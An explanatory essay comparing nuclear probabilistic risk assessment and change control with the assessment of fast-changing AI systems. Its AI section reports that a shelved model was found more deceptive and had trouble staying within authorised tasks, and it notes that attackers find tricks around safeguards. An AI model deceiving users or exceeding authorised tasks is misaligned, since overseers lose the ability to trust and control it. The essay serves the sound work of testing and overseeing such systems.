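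Agreement between two calculations cannot fill this gap. In 1975 Rasmussen's team estimated a 1 in 200 chance per year of a core melt somewhere in a fleet of 100 reactors. Siu and colleagues reach the same figure for core damage in today's American fleet, but they call the match largely a coincidence. The 1975 total included no numerical estimates for earthquakes or fires inside the plant. The newer one covers both, so other parts of the calculated risk must have fallen.

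### Scoring near misses

Core damage is rare, but plants often go part of the way towards it, in events that engineers call precursors. Lewis and colleagues had urged the NRC to study these events, and the agency set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response. Plant owners must report significant faults and disturbances. Analysts screen the reports, enter the more serious events into a risk model of the plant, and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

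The invented plant from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose that it loses outside power and one of its two generators does not start. The second generator works, and nobody outside the plant notices anything. The analyst treats the power cut and the first failure as certain, but gives the second generator its usual chance of failing. Since 5% of generator failures affect both machines, and the second might also fail for reasons of its own, that chance is about 6%. The crew then has a 10% chance of restoring power too late. The event scores

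0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006,

or about 6 in 1,000. This is its conditional core damage probability. A power cut with no known generator failure would score about 6 in 100,000, so the failed generator makes the event 100 times more serious.

Some precursors are hidden faults, such as a pump that was broken for a month but wasn't needed during that time. Analysts calculate how much such a fault increased the probability of core damage, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. Hidden faults can outnumber actual disturbances. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports 17 precursors for the 2013 fiscal year, 11 of them hidden faults.

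Analysts can also add up the scores and divide by the reactor-years to estimate how often cores are damaged. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents* identifies 52 significant events from 1969 to 1979, the period covered by the first results. The NRC gave the resulting estimate as roughly 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC later acknowledged that the estimate was controversial.

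Three events contributed heavily to the early estimate. One was Three Mile Island, which scores 1 because the core was damaged. One accident in 500 reactor-years is a rate of 2 per 1,000, so the estimate was partly an accident count. The others were a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and a loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California. Even without Three Mile Island, those two events would have been evidence that reactors were coming close to core damage more often than the 1975 study implied.

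Later results were better. For 1980 and 1981, Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that most disturbances and safety failures had become less frequent, although not every decrease was statistically significant. In *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, Forester counted 109 precursors with scores of at least 1 in a million at 51 reactors in 1982 and 1983. In 2024 the whole industry filed only 165 event reports. Hunter (2025) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that the first screening eliminated 141 of these. Analysts examined the other 24 as potential precursors, a number close to the historical low.

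This is real evidence of improvement, and it is available long before a fleet could show the same improvement by avoiding accidents. But precursor scores are only a partial check on risk assessments because, although the number of events comes from experience, analysts use the same kind of model to calculate how close each one came to disaster. If the model has no branch for a flood that reaches both generators, it will give too low a score to an event that brought the plant close to such a flood.

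### Accidents that changed the models

The Browns Ferry fire exposed a gap of this kind. Human error started the fire in March 1975, as Rasmussen's team was finishing its study. It burned through cables that served several supposedly independent safety systems. The builders had broken the rules for keeping those cables apart. Five and a half hours into the fire, the crew had lost control of all eleven relief valves and could no longer keep the pressure low. The only pump still supplying water was too small to be enough in the long run. The crew repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

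Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to their final report and put the chance that it would have led to a core melt at 1 in 300. Lewis and colleagues showed how weak the basis for such a number could be. The last four valves had failed after five and a half hours. The team treated this as the average of a random failure time, which implied a 63% chance that the valves would fail earlier. The arithmetic was correct, but the valves had not failed at random. They stopped because they had used up their supply of compressed air. The team's reasoning would give a car that once covered 250 miles on a full tank about a one-in-seven chance of covering 500 on the next.

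The 1975 study did not identify fire as an important cause of accidents. Over the following years, analysts developed detailed fire models and used them in assessments of the Zion and Indian Point plants. Analysts could also correct the models without waiting for an accident. The French calculation revealed the risk during shutdown and led the NRC to commission studies of two American plants. Assessments in many countries now cover that risk.

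Fukushima was a harsher test of the calculations. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, a tsunami much higher than its defences were built for flooded most of the backup generators, and three cores melted. Analysts had known for decades that losing all power could damage a core, and in 1978 Lewis and colleagues had listed floods and tsunamis among the events that could disable several safeguards at once. The event trees therefore included this kind of accident. The main failure was in judging how likely such a large tsunami was, which decades of generator tests could not help to estimate. The accident also damaged several reactors together, while most assessments considered one reactor at a time. Siu and colleagues still describe the methods for tsunamis and some other external hazards as less mature than those for failures inside a plant.

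### Why airliners have a better record to draw on

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, thinks better models would not solve the basic problem. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) he compares reactors with airliners. Both have to be so reliable that no test could confirm it before they enter service, and engineers in both industries rely on calculations full of judgements they cannot fully verify. Yet airliners have proved to be about as reliable as their makers claimed. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly, so that a new airliner closely resembles earlier ones with vast service experience, and to engineers learning from crashes. Reactors are far fewer and more varied, and they have too little operating experience to support the same confidence.

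Airliner fleets accumulate operating experience much faster than reactor fleets. A thousand airliners of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, log 3 million hours in a year. If none crashes in that year, we can say with 95% confidence that the type has fewer than one crash per million hours. With 100 reactors, the same test of the core damage limit takes 300 years, as calculated earlier.

Airliners keep this advantage only while their designs stay much the same. Boeing's 737 MAX closely resembled earlier 737s that had flown for decades, but it had new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people within five months in 2018 and 2019. The fault did not show up in the long record of the older 737s because they did not have the software.

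Downer also argues, in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), that nuclear experts protect the credibility of their calculations by explaining why an accident at one plant does not reflect on others. The NRC's reply to the worldwide accident counts fits that description. But such an explanation can still be correct, as it largely is for Chernobyl.

The best reply to Downer is that reactor engineers also use data from many component failures and decades of precursors, and that their calculated rates are now much closer to what the accident record can confirm. In 1975 the calculated rate was 300 times lower than the lowest rate that operating experience could confirm. The American record of one accident in 3,840 reactor-years now supports 95% confidence that the average rate is below about 1 in 800 reactor-years. That limit is still 25 times the average rate from recent assessments, but the gap has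 shrunk by a factor of 12 since 1975.

This reply works only if American reactors are similar enough to pool their records, an assumption Siu and colleagues reject even within the United States. It also helps little with new designs. Siu and colleagues report calculated core damage frequencies for new reactors of between 4 in 100 million and 2 in a million per reactor-year. Engineers would need 1.5 million reactor-years without an accident to confirm even the highest of these by experience.

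## What did nuclear regulators do where they could not calculate a risk?

Nuclear regulators have often had to decide whether a plant was safe enough without a risk estimate they could trust. Before 1975 they had no such estimate for any plant, and they still have none for sabotage. Analysts can produce figures for safety software and new reactor designs, but they have little experience to test those figures against. In all these cases, regulators relied mainly on requirements that an inspector could check more directly, such as limits on how much a containment building leaks or tests of whether guards can stop a mock attack.

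### Before 1975: pessimistic assumptions and layers of defence

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC, to provide "adequate protection" for the public, but did not define the phrase. According to the NRC's history of its safety goals, the commission told Congress in 1956 that designers should recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material and make those accidents acceptably improbable. It said they should also rely on containment and isolation to protect the public if one happened anyway. Nobody yet had the experience or methods to calculate how improbable the accidents were.

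Engineers instead picked a few severe accidents that a plant had to withstand, known as design-basis accidents. The standard one was a complete break of the largest cooling pipe. They analysed it using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that the plant lost outside power at the same time and that an important piece of safety equipment failed. A real accident of that kind would probably be milder than the one analysed, so a plant that passed the analysis would probably withstand it.

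Rules about distance from towns worked in a similar way. Under the 1962 siting rules, an applicant assumed that half of the core's radioactive iodine had escaped into the containment, which then leaked at its expected rate. The calculated dose to a person standing at the edge of the site for the next two hours could not exceed 300 rem to the thyroid or 25 rem to the whole body. The whole-body limit is about 80 times what an American gets from natural background radiation in a year. If the dose was too high, the applicant could buy more land, build a tighter containment or look for a more remote site.

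Such rules were much easier to check than an accident rate. An inspector could pump air into the containment and measure how quickly the pressure fell. But passing the test showed only that the plant met the rule. The NRC's history acknowledges that regulators did not directly address whether plants that met the rules were safe enough, or put a number on the risk they were accepting.

Regulators called the overall strategy defence in depth. Metal cladding surrounds the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the core, and the containment surrounds both. Distance from population centres and emergency plans add further protection. If engineers have misjudged one layer, another may still protect the public. The designers of Three Mile Island had not planned for the accident that happened there, but the containment still kept most of the radioactive material inside.

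Layers help much less when one cause can defeat several of them, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. A fixed list of accidents can also leave out important ones, such as the small pipe breaks that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study identified.

Regulators kept the layers of protection after they learned to calculate risks, partly because they doubted the calculations. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee drafted trial goals that proposed one limit for core melts and another for a large release after a melt. Its members thought the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures would make it hard to show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 reactor-years.

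In 1990 the commissioners approved a separate goal for a new generation of water-cooled reactors, that the containment should fail in no more than one core damage accident in ten. Without such a limit, a plant with a calculated core damage frequency of 1 in a million would meet today's limit on large early releases, 1 in 100,000, with no containment at all. If the true frequency were 100 times higher, people living nearby would have no containment to protect them.

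### Sabotage and the adversary who adapts

The NRC left sabotage out of its trial goals in 1983 and out of the final policy in 1986. *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021) quotes the commissioners' explanation that there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". The commissioners also promised to keep the risk at its "present very low level", so they judged it to be very low even though they had said they could not measure it.

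An environmental group challenged this position in court when the NRC licensed the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. The Third Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, accepted the agency's refusal to consider sabotage. According to ELR's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a summary of the case, the judges found it reasonable to conclude that existing methods could not meaningfully measure that risk. However, the court ruled that the agency had not adequately considered design changes that could reduce the harm from severe accidents.

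Engineers can estimate a failure rate for a pump because the pump's behaviour does not depend on the estimate, whereas an attacker's behaviour may. Suppose a plant has two gates, and analysts judge from past intrusions that 80% of attackers would choose the north one. The owner moves most of the guards there. Attackers who watch the site for a week then choose the south gate. The 80% estimate may have been accurate when the analysts made it, but it stopped being accurate because the owner moved the guards in response.

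Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this argument against using conventional risk assessment for terrorism. Unlike pumps, terrorists can gather information and compare attacks before they decide what to do. Brown and Cox add that an estimate of attack probabilities can be less accurate than a random guess if the attacker makes use of it. At the plant with two gates, a coin toss would have been a better forecast than the analysts' estimate.

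Other researchers disagree. Rios and Rios Insua note that Ezell and colleagues have defended event trees as a way to estimate terrorism risks. Engineers can use an event tree to calculate the chance of core damage once attackers have destroyed a particular pump, much as they would after a fire. But to get a yearly frequency of core damage, they also need a yearly frequency of attacks, and they have no stable basis for estimating it.

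The NRC therefore asks whether a plant could defeat a specified attack, not how often such attacks happen. It defines a "design basis threat", a hypothetical attacking force of specified size, weapons and skills, much as earlier regulators defined design-basis accidents. Since 1991 it has tested plants with mock attacks. After 11 September 2001 it held these exercises every three years instead of every eight, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). It also assumed a larger attacking force, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Officials had changed their minds about what the plants had to withstand, though the plants' fences and guards were no weaker than before.

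Mock attacks show how well the guards perform once an attack begins, but plants hold too few to measure this precisely. If a plant's guards stopped the attackers in all ten of its exercises over 30 years, its owner could say with 95% confidence only that the guards would fail less than 26% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Real attackers may also think of something the exercise planners did not.

The NRC is changing this system so that, after 2028, plant owners will run the exercises while NRC staff choose the target and observe. The agency will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that both sides would then concentrate on learning instead of winning. That may be true, but the labels were also the closest thing to a record of successes and failures.

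In June 2026 the NRC went further and proposed, in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), to replace many detailed security rules with performance-based criteria while keeping protection against "credible threats". In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that this could let owners greatly weaken their defences. Neither side can cite a reliable attack rate, so the NRC has to decide which threats are "credible" by the kind of judgement that Farmer wanted to remove from accident analysis.

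Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have suggested ranking attacks by difficulty instead of frequency. As Smith and colleagues describe the method, analysts assess how hard each possible attack would be to carry out and how bad its consequences would be if it succeeded. A plant's owner can then deal first with attacks that are both easy and severe, which are the ones an adaptive attacker would look for. A reviewer can examine the difficulty of an attack by studying the plant's defences. But difficulty scores cannot be combined into a yearly probability, so nobody can compare them with a limit such as 1 in 10,000.

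### Software, which does not wear out

Many plants use computers to detect trouble and shut down the reactor. Even well-made physical parts fail at some rate because they wear or corrode. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails whenever it meets conditions that trigger a mistake its programmers left in it. Its failure probability is therefore the probability that those conditions will arise, which can change completely when engineers move the program to a new setting.

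Installing a second copy of a program does not protect against programming mistakes, because the copy contains the same ones. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical navigation units with software from the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one number became too large for the space the programmers had reserved for it, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The software had worked on Ariane 4, but that record was little evidence of how it would behave on a different flight path.

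Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish very low failure rates for software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered targets such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Suppose an assessor starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

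t / (t + s).

After a year without failure, the program has an even chance of getting through a second year, but only about a 1 in 114,000 chance of getting through a billion hours. To justify much more confidence, an assessor must have had strong grounds for it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered careful development, experience with similar programs and mathematical proof, among other possible grounds, and concluded that none could support a claim so far beyond what anyone could test. For example, a proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

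Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined an obvious remedy, having separate teams write different programs for the same job. If two programs each failed independently in one hour out of 10,000, they would fail together in one hour out of 100 million. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested whether such failures are independent, using 27 programs that different people wrote from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. To measure how often two programs fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as they would test a single program with the same target.

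The rule of three used earlier shows which claims testing can support at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | How long it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 2 months at 50 simulated demands a day |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 20 months at the same pace |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years with 1,000 copies running |

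Strictly, engineers have to start again whenever they change the program, since a correction can introduce a new mistake.

British nuclear regulators deal with this by capping the reliability that an owner may claim. In the 2014 edition of its *Safety Assessment Principles*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation generally accepts no claim better than 1 failure in 100,000 demands where a shared cause could disable a whole safety system. For complex or novel systems, it may accept only 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The usual ceiling for computer-based systems has been 1 in 10,000, which is about the best reliability a determined owner could demonstrate by testing.

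The cap affects how engineers design a plant. Suppose that a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year and that core damage follows if the shutdown system fails. If the owner can claim only that the computer fails once in 10,000 demands, this kind of accident would be expected once in 10,000 years, which takes up the whole American core damage limit. The owner therefore has to add a second system that works differently. If that system fails once in 1,000 demands and shares no weakness with the first, both would fail together once in 10 million demands. The owner of Sizewell B, a plant in eastern England, paired its computer-based protection system with one that contained no software.

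Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, an industry standard published in 2011, instead of asking for a failure probability for software. Under the standard, engineers first judge how bad a failure would be. Software whose failure could cause a crash is level A, and its developers have to meet 71 objectives for planning, reviewing and testing it. Level D, for failures with minor effects, has 26 objectives, and level E has none. The standard warns against treating a level as a failure rate.

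The level of rigour depends on a judgement about how severe a failure would be, and that judgement can be wrong. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The software was designed to act on readings from a single sensor, and in both crashes those readings were false. Checking the code more thoroughly against its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

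Since 1993 the NRC has expected applicants to assume that a shared software fault disables the digital protection system, and to show that the plant could be kept safe by other means. Since 2023 applicants have also been able to use a risk assessment to argue that a particular fault poses too little risk to need a separate backup. The NRC does not set a cap like the British one.

### New reactors without an operating record

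The core damage frequencies that Siu and colleagues list for new reactors go down to 4 in 100 million per reactor-year. These designs may really be much safer than older ones. Their designers have learned from past assessments, and some new reactors rely on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, so there are fewer pumps and generators that could fail. But the lower the calculated figure, the more it depends on analysts having thought of everything. Suppose a reviewer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that they missed something serious enough to raise the true frequency to 1 in 10,000. That possibility alone adds

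0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million, which is two and a half times the calculated figure. Better data on pumps and valves would not reduce it.

The NRC has been reluctant to turn such low figures into requirements. By 1990 the industry was aiming for 1 in 100,000 for new designs. According to the NRC's history, the commission applauded this but declined to make it a regulatory limit. It expected new plants to be safer than old ones, and in 2020 it confirmed that the existing goals were an acceptable minimum. In 1993 it also approved a containment goal that does not use an overall accident rate. Under this goal, the containment of certain new designs should remain a reliable, leak-tight barrier for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents.

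Applicants must provide test evidence in place of an operating record. For the AP600, which uses gravity to supply emergency cooling water, researchers at Oregon State University built a quarter-height model with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. They could simulate a broken pipe and compare the result with the computer predictions. Applicants must also describe a risk assessment of the design and the assessment's results. Siu and colleagues explain that the plant's owner must meet further requirements for maintaining and upgrading that assessment by the time fuel is first loaded, and then throughout the plant's life.

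The usual measure of risk fits some new designs poorly. "Core damage" has no obvious meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt. In 2020 the NRC endorsed an industry method that avoids the term. Engineers plot each family of accidents on a chart by its frequency and the radiation dose at the site boundary. A line on the chart sets lower target frequencies for higher doses. For example, the target for a dose of 750 rem over 30 days is 5 in 10 million per year. The NRC's staff caution that the line is not a regulatory limit. Engineers also add up the risks from all the accidents and compare the totals with the 1986 health objectives.

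A demonstration reactor can provide some of the missing experience. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with results from reactors built under programmes of the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. They therefore have to show how far the demonstration reactor's results apply to the commercial one.

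Two years of accident-free operation at a demonstration reactor would show with 95% confidence only that accidents happen less than 1.5 times a year on average, which is too loose a limit to check a severe accident target. They could still show whether the coolant flows and the equipment behaves as the designers predicted.

Independent experts provide a further check. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses its advisory committee on new kinds of reactor and other matters important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The agency also wants to meet tighter licensing deadlines, so the committee will have to judge which designs are new enough to need its attention.

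### Why a calculated risk never decides alone

The NRC does not base a decision on a risk assessment alone, even where analysts have good data. The commissioners wrote in 1986 that the agency's safety goals were not meant to be the sole basis for licensing. A year later the advisory committee warned that risk assessments could not produce precise values, but it still expected the goals to make the staff's decisions more consistent.

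In a 1997 speech, Shirley Ann Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, described a "risk-informed" decision as one in which officials consider the calculated risk together with layered defence, good engineering practice and operating experience. In a "risk-based" decision, they would go by the calculated risk alone. Smith and colleagues treat her speech as close to the original definition of "risk-informed", and complain that nearly everyone who writes about the term redefines it.

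When an owner asks to change a plant, the NRC's staff look at how much the change would increase the calculated core damage frequency. Siu and colleagues give 1 in a million per reactor-year as the benchmark for a small increase. The staff also consider whether the plant would still comply with the regulations and keep enough layers of defence and safety margin, and how the owner would monitor the effects of the change.

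Suppose a plant's owner wants to remove a backup water tank, and the estimated increase in risk is only 5 in 10 million. The estimate may be that low because the analysts assumed the main cooling system was very unlikely to fail. If the tank is the only other source of water, the regulator's staff can refuse the request, because the plant would have no backup if that assumption was wrong.

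## Does an AI system stay the same long enough to be assessed?

A risk assessment describes a reactor or an AI system as it was when analysts studied it, and may no longer apply if the system changes afterwards. American reactors change slowly, and the NRC's rules keep each plant close to its analysts' description. AI developers replace their best models every few months, and people can greatly change what a model can do without altering the model itself.

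### How a reactor stays close to its description

The owner of a reactor describes its design in a safety analysis report, which must show that the plant could cope with certain accidents. The analysis holds only under certain conditions, so the NRC turns those conditions into operating limits, called technical specifications, and attaches them to the licence. For example, if the analysis assumes that the pressure of the cooling water never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, the NRC makes 1,325 the limit.

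Other limits apply to equipment. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, in the online edition of American federal regulations (eCFR), requires operators who lose a required pump to shut the reactor down or follow a remedy the specifications allow. Operators who exceed a limit protecting the barriers that hold in radioactive material must shut down and wait for the NRC's permission to restart.

Owners also modify their plants, and they can make some changes without permission. According to the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, they need a licence amendment if a change affects the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. These include more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident covered by the safety analysis report, and the possibility of a type of accident the report does not cover. An owner who makes a change without an amendment must record why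 no amendment was needed, keep the record for as long as the plant has a licence, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. In June 2026 the NRC endorsed an industry method that owners can use instead of the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

Nuclear plant owners must keep their safety documents current as the plant changes. The eCFR's *§ 50.71 Maintenance of records, making of reports* requires them to update the safety analysis report at least every 24 months. Owners of plants with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must also upgrade their probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) every four years. Any PRA used to support an owner's request should match the plant as built and operated, according to the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*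 (2018).

### Judging a change by the difference it makes

The NRC uses two benchmarks for modifications. The one given earlier, an added core damage frequency of 1 in a million per reactor-year, is the lower, and the agency calls any increase below it "very small".

| Increase per reactor-year | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change even if the owner has not calculated the plant's total |
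| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers the change only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider the change |

Analysts can usually estimate a difference more reliably than a total. As Siu and colleagues explain, both the "before" and "after" figures come from the same model, so many of its errors have little effect on the difference.

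Suppose analysts calculate that blackouts contribute 1 in a million to a plant's core damage frequency, and that accidents that don't involve the generators contribute 39 in a million. The owner wants to take the generators out of service for longer maintenance, which would raise the blackout contribution to 1.5 in a million. If the other accidents actually contribute 78 in a million, the plant's total is nearly twice what the analysts calculated, but the change still adds only 0.5 in a million.

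This works only for errors in parts of the model that the change does not affect. If crews are too late restoring power three times as often as the analysts assumed, the change raises the blackout figure from 3 to 4.5 in a million, and an increase of 1.5 is no longer very small. If the change makes an accident that nobody has modelled more likely, both calculations omit that accident, so the difference between them does not include the added risk.

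Small increases can also add up. A hundred changes that each added 0.9 in a million to the risk of core damage would together use up nine-tenths of the limit. The NRC therefore expects a plant's assessment to include the effects of earlier changes. It also expects owners to introduce a change in stages if they are unsure of its effects.

These controls keep each American plant close to its own description, which is enough to assess that plant. They never made the plants alike. Even among boiling-water reactors, one of the two types in use, estimates of core damage frequency differ twentyfold.

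### What stays fixed in an AI system

The most stable part of an AI system is a saved set of weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and uses to calculate its answers. Copies of the same weights are identical and stay that way, so what testers learn from one copy applies to every other copy used under the same conditions. Nuclear components are less uniform, since even two pumps from the same factory differ slightly and wear at different rates.

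But the conditions vary a great deal. A company that uses the model gives it standing instructions, such as to answer only questions about the company's products, and may connect it to tools that search the web, run programs or send email. The developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and revises them from time to time. Users bring new tasks, and attackers look for ways around the safeguards. A trick published in October may work against a model that passed its tests in June. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, therefore treat the whole system as the thing to assess, including the tools and interfaces around the model.

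Extra attempts alone can change a test result. Suppose a model completes one step of a cyberattack in 10% of attempts, and the attacker can tell when an attempt has succeeded. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20), but a reviewer who allowed one attempt per task would report 10%. At least one developer has based some reported results on five attempts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

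An AI model's test score can depend heavily on the setup used. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts models in unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). A reviewer who saw only the standard results would have thought GPT-6.2 Astra was the weaker model on this test.

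Tests of dangerous abilities can have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3, which does not measure such abilities. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires testers to match the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. The Future of Life Institute lists tools, prompts and computing time among the things testers may need to adjust.

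### A new model every few months

Developers also replace the weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*), published a safety report on another model in September (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*), and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

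Abilities can change a lot between such releases. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched its test in March 2026. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. A reactor's safety analysis report can go three times that long without an update.

Releases are so frequent that no model has a long record before its successor arrives. By the rule of three used earlier, five months without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model causes fewer than about seven catastrophes a year (3 divided by 5/12 of a year).

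Models accumulate experience in ordinary use much faster than reactors do. If a model holds 100 million conversations a day and a particular kind of failure does not occur for a month, developers can be 95% confident that the failure happens in fewer than 1 conversation in a billion. They can measure common failures this way long before they replace the model. The method works poorly for catastrophic misuse, because millions of ordinary requests provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a skilled attacker.

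How far an old model's record applies to a new one depends on how the two differ, which is hard to establish. An engineer who replaces a valve can use the plant's drawings to trace which systems it affects. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training fits the weights to data instead of following a design. Training that makes a model better at programming might also make it more likely to deceive its users, and developers cannot yet reliably detect such a change from the weights.

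This also weakens the case for relying on differences. A developer can compare two models' results on the same tests. But while the reactor's analysts knew that longer generator maintenance would leave some accidents unaffected, the developer has no similar assurance that behaviour outside the tests is the same in both models.

According to Reuters, OpenAI's shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI found these problems by testing the new model, and a good record for an earlier one could not have ruled them out.

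Even a small doubt about whether two models are alike can outweigh a long record. Suppose that extensive tests show that an old model complies with a certain dangerous request 1 time in 1,000. A reviewer is 90% sure that the new model is the same in this respect, but thinks that otherwise it would comply 1 time in 10. The reviewer's average estimate for the new model is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

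or about 1 in 90. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt, so another million tests of the old model would hardly change it. If the new model refused the request in 50 tests, however, the estimate would fall to about 1 in 940. Fresh tests are a cheap way to rule out frequent failures. For very rare ones, the number of tests needed is as large as ever, and testers have to start again with each model.

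### Rules on when to test again

AI developers have controls that partly correspond to the NRC's. The simplest is a version number, which lets reviewers and customers know which weights they are using. A developer can also keep an old version available for customers who need consistent behaviour. But two customers with the same version may have different tools and safeguards, so the number identifies the system only if the developer records those as well.

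The closest counterpart to the NRC's rules on modifications is in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies that sign it commit to a full risk assessment before they put one of the most capable models on the market, and to another if certain conditions arise later. They can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. They also run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, the computing power used in training or what the model has access to. They review the whole procedure at least once a year, or sooner if a model's abilities or tendencies have changed enough to undermine it.

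The companies choose and justify these trigger points themselves, whereas the NRC's eight criteria are part of federal regulations. The NRC's criterion about new types of accident would be especially demanding for AI. A developer would need permission before releasing a model that could carry out a kind of cyberattack that no earlier model could.

Companies have written their own rules too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's policy as of November 2025 required full testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that accounts for better methods as well as computing power. It also required full testing after six months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then reviewed the results. Other developers have also committed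 to testing whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of ability, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Such triggers can miss important changes. Claude Fable 5.2 came only five months after Claude Fable 5, so a six-month trigger might not have required new tests. A trigger based on training would also have missed the difference between 70.3% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, because it came from a different setup. The Code of Practice allows but does not require companies to choose triggers that would catch a change in tools or computing time.

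A developer could copy the reactor's operating limits more directly. If testers assumed a model could not run programs and would get no more than five attempts at a task, the developer could enforce both restrictions and test again before lifting them. It could also give a new model to a small group of users first, much as the NRC expects owners to phase in uncertain changes. Customers would wait longer for new features, but the assessment would describe the system they were using.

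### Arguing that a new model resembles an old one

Companies that sign the European code can avoid some of this work by showing that a new model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this step for a similarly safe model, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. To establish similarity, they compare the models' test scores and features such as their architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. They usually have to compare the new model with another of their own, because competitors rarely share enough detail. The code's provision for published safety summaries also doesn't apply to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

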